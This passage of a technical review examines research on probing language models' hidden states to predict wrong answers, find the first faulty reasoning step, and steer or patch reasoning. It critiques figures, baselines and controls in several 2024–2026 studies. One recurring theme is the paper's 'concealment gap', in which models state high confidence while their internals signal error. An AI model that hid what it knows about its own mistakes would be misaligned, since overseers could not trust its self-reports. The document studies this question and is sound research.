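The paper's headline figure of 0.95 is the best held-out score, from Qwen2.5 3B. The other four held-out scores were between 0.72 and 0.85. The cross-validated scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same five parts to choose the layer. The best layer also varied widely, from 25% of the way through Phi-3.5-mini to 96% of the way through Qwen2.5 1.5B. It fell within the 70% to 85% range that the paper emphasises in only three of the nine models.

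On the 3B model, the probe clearly beat several common alternatives. Agreement among five sampled answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82, but took five times as much compute as generating one answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.72, the average probability of the tokens it wrote gave 0.68, and its stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 gave 0.67. Finding a truth direction in the same hidden states without labels gave 0.72.

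Unlike the probe, none of these alternatives was trained on labelled solutions to similar problems. A text classifier trained on the same 100 complete traces would be a fairer comparison, but the team did not test one. Even length might have done well, as it did for other models in Althoubi's experiment.

Some of the high scores may come from detecting truncated traces rather than faulty reasoning. Yuan and colleagues capped chains of thought at 512 tokens, or 1,024 in what they call full runs, and do not report how many traces hit the cap. A truncated trace counts as wrong because it has no final answer, and it usually stops mid-sentence, while a finished trace stops just after its answer. A probe on the last token could easily tell the two apart without any information about the reasoning. The 72B model solved fewer problems than the 1.5B model, so many of its traces were probably truncated,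 and its probe scored highest. On the 3B model, 20 training problems were enough for a cross-validated AUROC of 0.96, which would also fit a cue this obvious.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), many of the answers first counted as errors were unfinished solutions. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of its answers to grade-school problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

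The mathematics probes did not transfer well to a different kind of task. When Yuan and colleagues applied them to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the AUROC was 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. Probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself scored 0.54 and 0.69 on new questions. The team concludes that errors in different subjects have different directions in hidden space. The poor transfer would also make sense if some mathematics probes were partly detecting unfinished traces.

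### What "knowing" adds to "predictable from"

A hidden state can predict an error without representing it. Kirin gives the example of a teacher who expects wrong answers to hard problems and is often right without watching the student. Saying that a model knows its solution is wrong implies at least that the signal is about this particular attempt, not just the problem, and suggests that the model can act on the signal.

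Yuan and colleagues base their claim partly on the first reasoning step of the 3B model, where their probe scored 0.79 and the word-count classifier 0.59. The team calls the difference of 0.20 a concealment gap:

Δ = AUROC of the hidden-state probe − AUROC of the text classifier

It interprets a positive gap as information that is present in the hidden states but absent from the text. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the text classifier. Kirin compared a probe with three text classifiers, all using the first 48 tokens of answers to logic questions. The probe scored 0.76, a word-count classifier scored 0.64, and two fine-tuned language models scored 0.55 and 0.77. The gap was therefore large, moderate or absent, depending on the text classifier. The best text classifier's score fell to 0.52 when Kirin changed how he labelled answers. On complete traces, the richer text baseline of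 Subhnil and colleagues nearly closed the gap.

The samples are also small. The score of 0.79 comes from 89 traces and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. The paper gives a sample size of 200 for the comparison with the text classifier. On the 89 traces, a probe on the end of the whole trace scored only 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the same model on the 200 new problems. The paper does not explain this difference, but uses the lower figure to claim that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance.

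A first-step score of 0.79 is possible even if the model has not detected any error. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on hidden states from before the model began its answer predicted success with an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings and above 0.8 in several. The model had not yet written any reasoning that could be wrong, so these probes can only be detecting how hard the problem is for the model. The same information is still available after the first step.

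Yuan and colleagues also compare the probe's predictions with the models' stated confidence, which averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of wrong solutions, the stated confidence was at least 4 while the probe put the probability of an error above 0.5. They call these cases unfaithful. But stated confidence was nearly always high, so this percentage mostly reflects how often the probe flagged wrong solutions.

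A model's stated confidence is a poor measure of what it can tell about its own work. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that models asked for a confidence score used almost only the two ends of the scale, and that their error rates were about the same at both. A model that answers this way may lack access to the relevant information, or may just be bad at using the scale.

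The paper uses the idea of a hidden error loosely, as one of its own examples shows. The model has to work out how much milk a farmer's 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly gets 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7, a mistake that anyone who reads the second step can see. The probe gives an error probability of 0.93, while the model states a confidence of 5 out of 5.

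The best evidence that the signal reflects the attempt rather than the problem's difficulty comes from comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, which left 13 to 24 problems for each of four ordinary models. Wrong solutions had higher average error scores in all four models, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match its table.

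These differences are modest, equivalent to AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.69 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The 3B model's AUROC would be about 0.65, far below its headline 0.95, so much of what the probe detects seems to vary between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, the one reasoning model, wrong solutions had slightly lower error scores than right ones. With only 14 problems, the true difference could be zero or modest in either direction.

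Kirin ran a larger version of this control. Across 1,164 new logic questions, features of the question together with token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did (AUROC 0.681 and 0.683). In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. The probe therefore probably detects something beyond difficulty, but the word-count classifier did equally well, scoring the right answer higher in 75% of pairs.

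The signal may also have little to do with any specific error. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one, and the probe did well only on those pairs (76% ranked correctly, against 52% for the rest), so it may have been detecting how early the answer came. On grade-school mathematics, it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is too close to chance to show any effect.

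Goel and colleagues planted errors by replacing one intermediate result in an arithmetic solution with a wrong value, then had the model finish the problem. Across five setups of Qwen and Llama models, a probe detected the altered solutions with an AUROC above 0.98. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training data. But its score did not predict whether the planted error would make an otherwise correct answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

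Detecting a planted error comes closer to knowing about an error than predicting failure does, because the probe responds to something definitely wrong in the text. The results also show that a probe can detect errors without predicting failure well. This second finding is less certain than the first because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, which left few correct answers for the planted errors to change. A probe trained directly to predict failure might also have predicted it better.

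### Four attempts to use the signal

If a model could act on the signal, strengthening or weakening it should change how well the model reasons. Yuan and colleagues first tried steering. They took the probe's weight vector, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction ŵ, and changed hidden states during generation:

h′ = h − α (h·ŵ) ŵ

With α = 1, this removes the part of the hidden state that lies along ŵ. With α = 2, it reverses that part, and with α = 8, the reversed part is seven times as large as the original. Values of α up to 5 changed accuracy by 0 to 3 percentage points. At α = 8, accuracy fell from 53% to 47% on the 3B model and rose from 60% to 64% on the 7B model. The paper reports no comparison with random directions.

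Next, the team sampled up to 12 solutions per problem and used the probe to select the one least likely to be wrong. With 12 samples, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 samples was right in 88% of problems. On the 7B model, selecting with the probe gave 70% accuracy, slightly below the 72% for a random choice.

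This result is compatible with an AUROC of 0.95, because a probe can get a high AUROC across problems by separating easy problems from hard ones. That doesn't help it choose among answers to a single problem, since they all share that problem's difficulty. To choose among them, the probe has to detect the much smaller differences between attempts.

The third attempt was to prompt the model to review its work. Doing this for every solution lowered accuracy by three points on both models. Keeping whichever of the two versions the probe rated better restored the original accuracy. When the team triggered the review only for solutions it knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. Even a perfect detector would therefore have gained almost nothing, evidently because the models' ability to revise was too limited.

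Finally, the team used activation patching. For problems with both right and wrong solutions, it mixed hidden states from a right solution into a new run:

h′ = (1 − α) h_wrong + α h_correct

At α = 0.5, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero and the 7B model's from 33% to 7%. Replacing the states completely did less damage, leaving the 3B model at 35% and the 7B model unchanged at 33%. Subtracting the error direction on these problems raised the 7B model's accuracy to 47%. The percentages are consistent with as few as 23 trials on the 3B model and 15 on the 7B model, so that gain may be only two more correct answers.

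Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can detect errors but not correct them. The patching result only weakly supports this. Two solutions to the same problem use different words, so the same position in each may fall in quite different parts of the argument. Mixing their states could therefore ruin the output whether or not the error signal has any effect. Mixing in states from another wrong solution would have been a useful control.

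The steering test is more relevant, but a probe's weights are a questionable choice of steering direction. They are trained to separate two groups and may point well away from the line between the groups' averages. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured this for 150 other probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. The difference between the averages was almost the same as a vector computed from how the hidden states vary with the probe's output. The median cosine between that vector and the probe's weights was only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. Another problem is that the simplified code printed by Yuan and colleagues applies weights learned from rescaled hidden states to states it has not rescaled.

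Other experiments also suggest that such signals are often only readouts. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), steering changed what a probe for problem difficulty measured, but not how long the model reasoned. Goel and colleagues had the model recompute the planted wrong value. Their probe then flagged 32% to 39% of the altered solutions, down from at least 96%, but accuracy did not improve. Kirin tried steering, restarting from slightly altered states, giving hard questions more passes through the layers, and training a small add-on to respond to a chosen direction. None of these improved the answers. Using the probe to decide when not to answer did help. When the model answered only the 70% of questions that the probe rated highest, its accuracy on them was 4.2 points higher than when the questions were chosen using simpler features.

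The evidence is mixed. The Microsoft team improved results on longer problems by steering the model toward an average correct path. In another experiment, suppressing a single transcoder feature corrected an arithmetic mistake.

### Choosing answers by their distance from past successes

Hidden states have sometimes done better at choosing among finished answers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, describe a method with no trained classifier. It takes the hidden states at every layer at the start and end of the model's reasoning and subtracts one from the other:

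Δ = h_end − h_start

The team computed this difference for 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and averaged each group. The results are a success centre and a failure centre. For a model with L layers, the distance from a new solution to a centre V is

d(Δ, V) = (1/L) · (‖Δ_1 − V_1‖ + … + ‖Δ_L − V_L‖)

CLUE gives a solution the class of the nearer centre. To choose among several solutions, it ranks them only by distance from the success centre. All attempts at one problem have the same start state, so their ranking depends only on their end states. Subtracting the start state mainly helps to compare solutions to different problems.

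CLUE classified solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, as right or wrong with about 81% accuracy for both of the models tested. This is much better than labelling every solution "wrong" for Nemotron 1.5B, which would have been 55% accurate. But Polaris 4B got 79% of its solutions right, so labelling every one "right" would have been almost as accurate as CLUE.

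The team then ranked 64 solutions to each problem in AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPQA, it used centres built only from mathematics.

| Model | Test | Majority vote, all 64 | CLUE's first choice | Majority vote, CLUE's top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | GPQA | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
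| Polaris 4B | AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Polaris 4B | AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Polaris 4B | GPQA | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | GPQA | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

An AIME year has 30 problems, so each problem solved adds 3.3 points. The largest gain, from 56.7% to 70%, is four problems, and the other AIME gains are one or two. When CLUE had to pick one solution, as the probe did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, it clearly beat the majority vote only for Nemotron on AIME 2024. On GPQA, for both larger models, its first choice did worse than the vote. Most of its advantage elsewhere comes from removing bad solutions before a vote.

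The remaining difference may be due to the models. Liang and colleagues found that CLUE barely matched or fell short of a majority vote for two models trained to imitate good solutions. It worked better for Nemotron and Polaris, which were trained with rewards for right answers and so also learned from failures. The team suggests that this training separates right from wrong reasoning in hidden space. This is plausible, and Yuan and colleagues tested selection only on two ordinary chat models. But a comparison of four models on 30 problems is too small to establish it, and CLUE also had far more data than the probe, with 20,000 labelled solutions compared to 100.

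### Right answers from chains that ended wrong

Patching has also produced encouraging results. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each grade-school problem twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with only the answer allowed. They then copied one hidden state from the reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

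Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% when it reasoned. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including 205 of the 211 that Llama had got wrong when it reasoned. In one of those 205 problems, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The original reasoning left out the number of cats and gave an answer of six days. After the team copied in a single state from the word "need", the model correctly answered two.

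The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any patch works, and the team tried every token of the reasoning at every second layer, which is nearly 2,900 attempts for a typical chain of about 180 tokens. In chains that had ended wrong, an average of 12.6% of patches worked. The 99.5% is comparable to the 88% of problems on which the 3B model of Yuan and colleagues had at least one right answer among 12 samples, because both figures require only one success per problem, and finding it requires already knowing the answer.

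A successful patch need not contain the solution, either. It may just make the model ignore the instruction to answer directly and start reasoning afresh. The patched model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer. States from early in the chain worked better than later ones. With enough room to write, copying from the same relative position and layer in every chain could solve 80% of the problems, close to what Llama achieves by reasoning normally.

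The content of the state matters. Mehrafarin and colleagues took patches that had worked and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of them still led to the right answer. This rules out disturbance alone as the main explanation, but a state that carries the instruction "reason step by step" would also do better than a random vector.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, published in November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas went further and built a direction for each question. They patched every state of a chain at a late layer, checked the answers, and averaged the states that worked (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻). The direction is

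d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt, z, to point along d without changing its length:

z′ = ‖z‖ · d / ‖d‖

They did this once, before the model wrote anything. Across 25 kinds of task, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned. Pointing the state toward c⁻ instead lowered accuracy to 9%, although both averages came from the same chain. This is strong evidence that these directions affect the answer.

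But building these directions requires the correct answer, which determines which states count as successes. Each direction may therefore partly encode that answer, especially for yes-or-no questions. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions used to compute the average. Training a model to predict the direction from the prompt didn't improve accuracy either.

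This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' failed attempt at steering, which also used one direction for all problems. A hidden state can strongly affect the answer to its own question even if no general direction corrects wrong reasoning. How the states were changed probably matters too. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the state at every new token toward c⁺, accuracy fell to 6%, almost as low as in the half-strength patching test. Changing one state before the answer begins lets the model run normally from there, while repeated changes keep interfering with what it has just computed.

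Both teams worked with Qwen2.5 7B, but on different problems. Neither has tested whether a probe for wrong answers responds when a question-specific direction corrects the answer. If the probe's error score fell only when the answer became right, the probe would be tracking something that affects the answer. If the score stayed the same after the correction, that would be much better evidence than the patching test provides that the probe tracks something with no effect on the answer.

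## Finding the first wrong step from sudden movement between steps

A probe that predicts that an answer will be wrong doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. In May 2026, Alvarez and Baheri presented GeoReason, a method for finding the first wrong step. It assumes that correct reasoning moves smoothly through hidden space from step to step, and that a first error appears as a sudden jump. One version finds errors well but needs to know in advance which steps are correct. The version without this knowledge found the first error less often than a simple uncertainty score on the main benchmark, and it failed on models it was not trained on.

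### Labels for the first wrong step

Testing such a detector requires solutions with the error marked. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error such as a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition.

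The experts marked only the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still lead to a wrong answer. Subhnil and colleagues used a different target, the step after which the model can no longer recover. The first error may not be that step, because a model can notice a wrong step and repair it.

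Experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. For the benchmark, three experts judged each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The benchmark excludes the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, so it leaves out many of the ambiguous cases that a detector would encounter in use. Among the faulty solutions that remain, the first three experts all agreed on 67% at grade-school level but on only 48% in the hardest set.

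The labels also show that a correct final answer is an unreliable guide to whether the reasoning is correct. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 52% on the hardest set.

### Measuring a jump

GeoReason uses mean step vectors h_t from the model's last layer. They depend heavily on topic and wording, so the method first compares each one with the correct steps of the same trace:

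h̃_t = (h_t − h̄) / (σ + ε)

Here h̄ is the mean of the trace's correct steps, σ is their typical spread per dimension, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The next stage reduces the vectors to 16 dimensions with contrastive principal component analysis. This method keeps the directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps, whereas the ordinary version keeps those with the greatest variation. In its basic form, it scores a direction by the squared difference between the two groups' means, plus the variance of the first errors, minus the variance of the correct steps. Suppose that in one direction the means are equal and the variances are 10 for first errors and 9 for correct steps. The score is 0 + 10 − 9 = 1. If the means differ by 2 in another direction and the variances are 5 and 1, the score is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8. The contrastive method chooses the second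 direction, while the ordinary method would choose the first because the vectors vary more there.

GeoReason then describes how the projected vector z_t moves. Its velocity is the length of the latest move, ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖. Its acceleration is the size of the change from one move to the next, ‖z_t − 2z_{t−1} + z_{t−2}‖. A direction score gives the cosine of the angle between the two moves. Here is a trace with four steps in two dimensions:

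| Step | Projected vector | Velocity | Acceleration | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | – | – | – |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | 3 | 3.2 | 0 |

The first two moves are both (1, 0). The third is (0, 3), which is three times as long and at a right angle to them. The second and third moves differ by (−1, 3), so the acceleration is the length of that difference, √10, or about 3.2.

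If a fifth step went back to (3, 0), its velocity would be 3.2 and its acceleration 6.1, so a return to normal can look more abrupt than the error. GeoReason therefore treats only the first alarm as the location of the error.

The detector can also recognise wrong steps by their position, because its inputs include measurements of movement, the projected vector itself and the vector's distance from the centre. Alvarez and Baheri did not test the detector without the last two inputs, so it is hard to know how much the jumps contribute.

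### The teacher and the student

A small neural network called the teacher turns these measurements into an error probability for each step. The normalisation uses the mean of the correct steps, so the teacher needs the correct labels for every trace, including test traces. Nobody could use it as a detector, since anyone who had the labels would already know where the error was. Alvarez and Baheri present it as a diagnostic tool that shows how much signal the hidden states contain.

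The student is a bidirectional recurrent network that reads a trace's raw step vectors forwards and backwards. It learns from the labels and the teacher's probabilities but needs neither once trained, which makes it the usable version. It needs the complete trace, so it cannot give a warning while the model is still writing.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the first alarm falls on the first error. Scores of correct steps must stay close to a normal level μ, with large deviations exponentially rare. The first error must usually score at least γ above μ, and the measured scores must usually be accurate to within γ/4. A cutoff at μ + γ/2 then finds the right step with a probability of at least

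1 − α − β − (τ − 1) · q

where α is the chance that the measurements are too inaccurate, β is the chance that the error makes too small a jump, and τ is the position of the first error. The last quantity, q, limits the chance that a given correct step scores γ/4 or more above normal. With α = 0.02, β = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the guarantee is 83% for an error at step 11 and 63% for one at step 31, because every earlier correct step is another chance of a false alarm.

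The theorem shows that the method works if errors cause jumps larger than the normal variation. Experiments are needed to test whether real errors cause jumps that large.

### Results on familiar data

Alvarez and Baheri tested GeoReason on ProcessBench and on PRM800K, another set of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step. They compared it with a linear probe on the step vectors, a score computed from the model's attention, and token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

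| Detector | ProcessBench, AUROC per step | ProcessBench, first error found | PRM800K, AUROC per step | PRM800K, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 68.7% | 0.99 | 88.4% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% | 1.00 | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% | 0.91 | 68.8% |
| Attention score | 0.62 | 43.8% | 0.48 | 49.2% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% | 0.55 | 43.8% |

On ProcessBench, the student ranked steps much better than entropy did but found the first error less often. Its 34.4% accuracy at finding the first error may show very little skill. About 35% of the benchmark's solutions contain no error, and Alvarez and Baheri do not specify whether these count toward the accuracy. If they do, a detector that never flagged a step would score about as well as the student.

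The AUROC of 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so late steps are wrong more often than early ones, and a detector can score well by recognising position. For two six-step solutions, one with its first error at step 4 and one with no error, ranking the steps by number alone gives an AUROC of 0.83. The student reads whole traces in order and could easily use position in this way, but the paper has no position-only baseline.

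The nearly perfect result on PRM800K may have a similar explanation. According to Zheng and colleagues, the complete solutions in one part of its test set all stop at the first wrong step. If the data used for GeoReason had this form, the student could find the error by flagging the last step of an unfinished solution. This might be why the student did better than its teacher on PRM800K.

The comparison also leaves out detectors that read the text. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained language models to judge each step after reading the whole solution and their own verdicts on earlier steps. Averaged over all of ProcessBench, their 14-billion-parameter model found the first error in 71% of the faulty solutions and accepted 84% of the sound ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that newer ones have long overtaken, scored 80% and 95% without training for the task. Both did better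 than even the teacher's 68.7%, whichever solutions that figure covers.

ProcessBench supplies finished solutions by other models, so the hidden states in this test mostly come from a model reading another model's reasoning. A text verifier does the same, which makes the comparison fairer. The student needs less compute because it uses one pass of the model over the text and a small extra network, while GPRM's models write out an analysis of every step.

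### New models and new tasks

Alvarez and Baheri also tested whether detectors transfer between models, using one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They trained detectors on the hidden states of each model and tested them on those of the other two. The student had an AUROC of about 0.94 on the model it was trained on, but only 0.33 to 0.59 on the others, and it did worse than guessing in four of the six transfers. The teacher had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.92 in every combination. Alvarez and Baheri do not name the benchmark they used for these figures.

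The student's failure is expected, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. The hundredth number in a Qwen hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth number in a Llama hidden state, so a detector that reads raw coordinates would first need a way to translate between them.

Transfer between tasks is a fairer test because the coordinates stay the same. The team trained each detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. Two of the four datasets were HaluEval, which contains model-generated hallucinations, and TruthfulQA, which tests factual truthfulness.

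| Dataset left out of training | Teacher, AUROC | Student, AUROC | Teacher, first error found | Student, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.59 | 0.63 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| PRM800K | 0.69 | 0.51 | 49.8% | 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 0.87 | 0.58 | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.91 | 0.51 | 89.0% | 50.4% |

The student was close to guessing on three of the four. The paper calls the teacher's transfer stable, but the teacher's AUROC on ProcessBench fell from 0.91 to 0.59, slightly below the student's. The teacher transferred well only to the two datasets that are not about mathematics.

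Hidden-state detectors can do better than this on new tasks. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, trained a small network on Qwen3 8B's hidden states from about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems, with each step labelled by the model itself. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing is roughly the share of wrong steps. Their detector scored 0.50 on mathematics, compared with 0.13 for random guessing, and 0.67 on unfamiliar planning and general-knowledge questions, compared with 0.37. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, yet it about matched the best text verifier, which has 7 billion, on mathematics (0.51) and beat it on the unfamiliar tasks (0.60). Ni and colleagues read every layer of the model, while GeoReason reads only the last, which may explain some of the difference. They trained a separate detector for each model, so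 their results do not solve the problem of moving a detector from one model to another.

Some evidence suggests that movement transfers better than position. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compared two detectors that pick the right answer from a list. On familiar science questions, a probe on a single layer's hidden state chose correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a detector given only the changes between layers. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the probe's lead shrank to 0.9 points. The hidden state also contained much more information about the answer's wording, which a probe can wrongly learn to rely on. Adding limited information about position to the movement detector improved its accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks by up to 12%. However, the study measured movement between layers rather than between reasoning steps, and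 the detectors did not have to locate an error.

### How much the labels help the teacher

Alvarez and Baheri attribute the teacher's steady results across models to a signal inherent in the geometry of reasoning. Much of the teacher's performance could instead come from the labels it uses to normalise each trace.

GeoReason compares each step with the mean of the correct steps in its trace. Each correct step pulls that mean toward itself, which alone makes wrong steps farther from it on average. Suppose correct and wrong steps were independent draws from the same distribution. In a trace with n correct steps, the average squared distance from the mean would still be (n + 1)/(n − 1) times as large for a wrong step as for a correct one. The ratio is 3 for two correct steps and 1.67 for four. With four correct steps and 16 independent Gaussian dimensions of equal spread, ranking steps by this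 distance would give an AUROC of about 0.84 without any real signal.

The effect is most extreme when a trace has only one correct step, because the mean is then that step and the spread is zero. GeoReason places the correct step exactly at the centre, and dividing by the tiny constant ε puts the wrong steps extremely far from it. Such traces are probably common, since many of the errors in ProcessBench occur within the first few steps. If the first step is wrong, the formula is undefined because there are no correct steps to average.

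In a faulty trace, all the steps labelled correct come before all those labelled wrong, so even when there are many correct steps, their mean describes the beginning of the trace. Any gradual change of topic or vocabulary then looks like a departure from correct reasoning.

These effects would be much the same in any model, which could explain why the teacher transfers so well. The paper does not specify whether the team applied the 16 directions found in Qwen to Llama's hidden states or found new directions for Llama. If it reused Qwen's directions, they would be more or less arbitrary in Llama, and a nearly unchanged score would suggest that most of the teacher's performance comes from the normalisation. If it found new directions, it used Llama's labels to do so.

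The labels probably do not explain everything. They should help just as much when the teacher moves to a new dataset, yet its score on ProcessBench fell sharply when ProcessBench was left out of training. First errors also lay outside the normal range of correct steps (one standard deviation) in 84% of cases, compared with 41% for the steps after them. The labels alone would push both groups outward, so this difference suggests that something happens at the first error. But some of the difference comes from how the projection was fitted, since later steps were given a quarter of the weight of first errors.

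A simple control that could settle much of this would be to train the teacher on false labels, made by choosing a random step in each error-free solution and labelling that step and all later ones as wrong. Any AUROC above 0.5 on new traces would then come from the labels and the order of the steps. Alvarez and Baheri report no such control. Another useful test would be to normalise each trace by its first two or three steps, which needs no labels and would also work in practice.

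Other measurements offer only mixed support for the idea that hidden states move smoothly during correct reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura found that reasoning models' hidden states made larger jumps between tokens in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, although an average over a whole trace can hide a single jump between steps. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) found no substantial difference in movement between right and wrong reasoning in a model that reasons in vectors without writing text.

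### Error directions in a few attention heads

In another study from May 2026, *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues looked for errors in a smaller part of the model, the individual attention head, and did not need labels for the traces they tested. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each produce an output vector. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong ones. For each head, they subtracted the average output in right solutions from the average in wrong solutions to the same problem, which removes most of what depends on the problem. They then found the few directions that best describe these differences across problems. To compute a head's error score, they subtracted its average output over all correct solutions from its current output, projected the result onto those directions and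 squared its length.

In Llama 3.1 8B, only a small number of heads carried the signal. Li and colleagues used an AUROC of 0.65 as the threshold for an informative head, far below the GeoReason teacher's 0.91. The two figures measure different things, since Li and colleagues classified whole solutions and GeoReason classifies steps. Still, the lower figure seems a better guide to what a detector can achieve without labels for the trace it is checking. Li and colleagues also scored each solution by its highest value at any token, which gives longer solutions more chances to score high. Wrong solutions are often longer, so length may account for some of the signal.

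The team proposes that heads drift at the moment of the error, but its labels cover only whole solutions. The team did not test whether the score rises at the first wrong step, though the labels in ProcessBench would allow this.

The method also steers the model. When a head's score exceeds a cutoff based on correct solutions, the method removes some or all of the output's deviation along the error directions. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.0% for Llama and from 61.4% to 64.8% for Google's Gemma 4 E4B. On grade-school problems, the gains were 0.7 and 1.4 points. The confidence intervals with and without steering overlap in all four cases. Llama's 53.0% is also the best result among six settings the team tried on MATH-500. Two settings reached it and the other four gave between 49.2% and 50.2%, so the gain on new problems is probably closer to two points than to five.

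## Telling kinds of failure apart and finding the step that ruins a solution

A model can recover from its first wrong step, so in October 2026 Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step after which the model can no longer reach the right answer. They also tested whether hidden states show why an attempt failed. Their probes could recognise wrong answers, but no single probe located the step that ruined the solution better than a rule based only on the number of steps in the trace.

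### Three kinds of failure

What to do after a wrong answer depends on why it is wrong. If the model can't solve the problem, further attempts waste compute. If it can but happened to fail, another attempt may succeed. If one bad step spoiled a promising solution, it may be best to restart from just before that step.

The team separated these cases with rollouts. They cut off a wrong trace after a given step, let the model continue from there several times, and counted how often the model reached the right answer. Repeating this along the trace gives a series of success rates, starting at step 0, before any reasoning.

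A wrong trace is a "capability gap" if the success rate is 10% or less at every point tested. It is a "near miss" if the rate is still above 10% at the last point, so the model could still have reached the right answer. In the remaining traces, the rate is above 10% at some point and later falls to 10% or less for good. The team calls such a ruined trace a PIT, and the step where this lasting fall happens its PIT step.

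The experiment used Qwen3 4B and 8B on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Each model produced 144,000 traces, and about 20% of the 4B model's traces and 17% of the 8B model's were wrong. The team ran eight rollouts at steps 0, 1 and 2 and at every second step after that, then retested some points with sixteen. Capability gaps accounted for more than half of the wrong traces, ruined traces for nearly 40%, and near misses for less than 10%.

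### The best success rate still to come

Success rates can fall and recover, so the lowest rate is a poor guide to where a solution failed. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compute the best rate at the current step or any later one:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T)

Here V_t is the success rate from step t, and T is the last step. The PIT step is the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. Suppose eight rollouts at each step of a short trace give these rates:

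| Step | Success rate from this step | Best rate from this step on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

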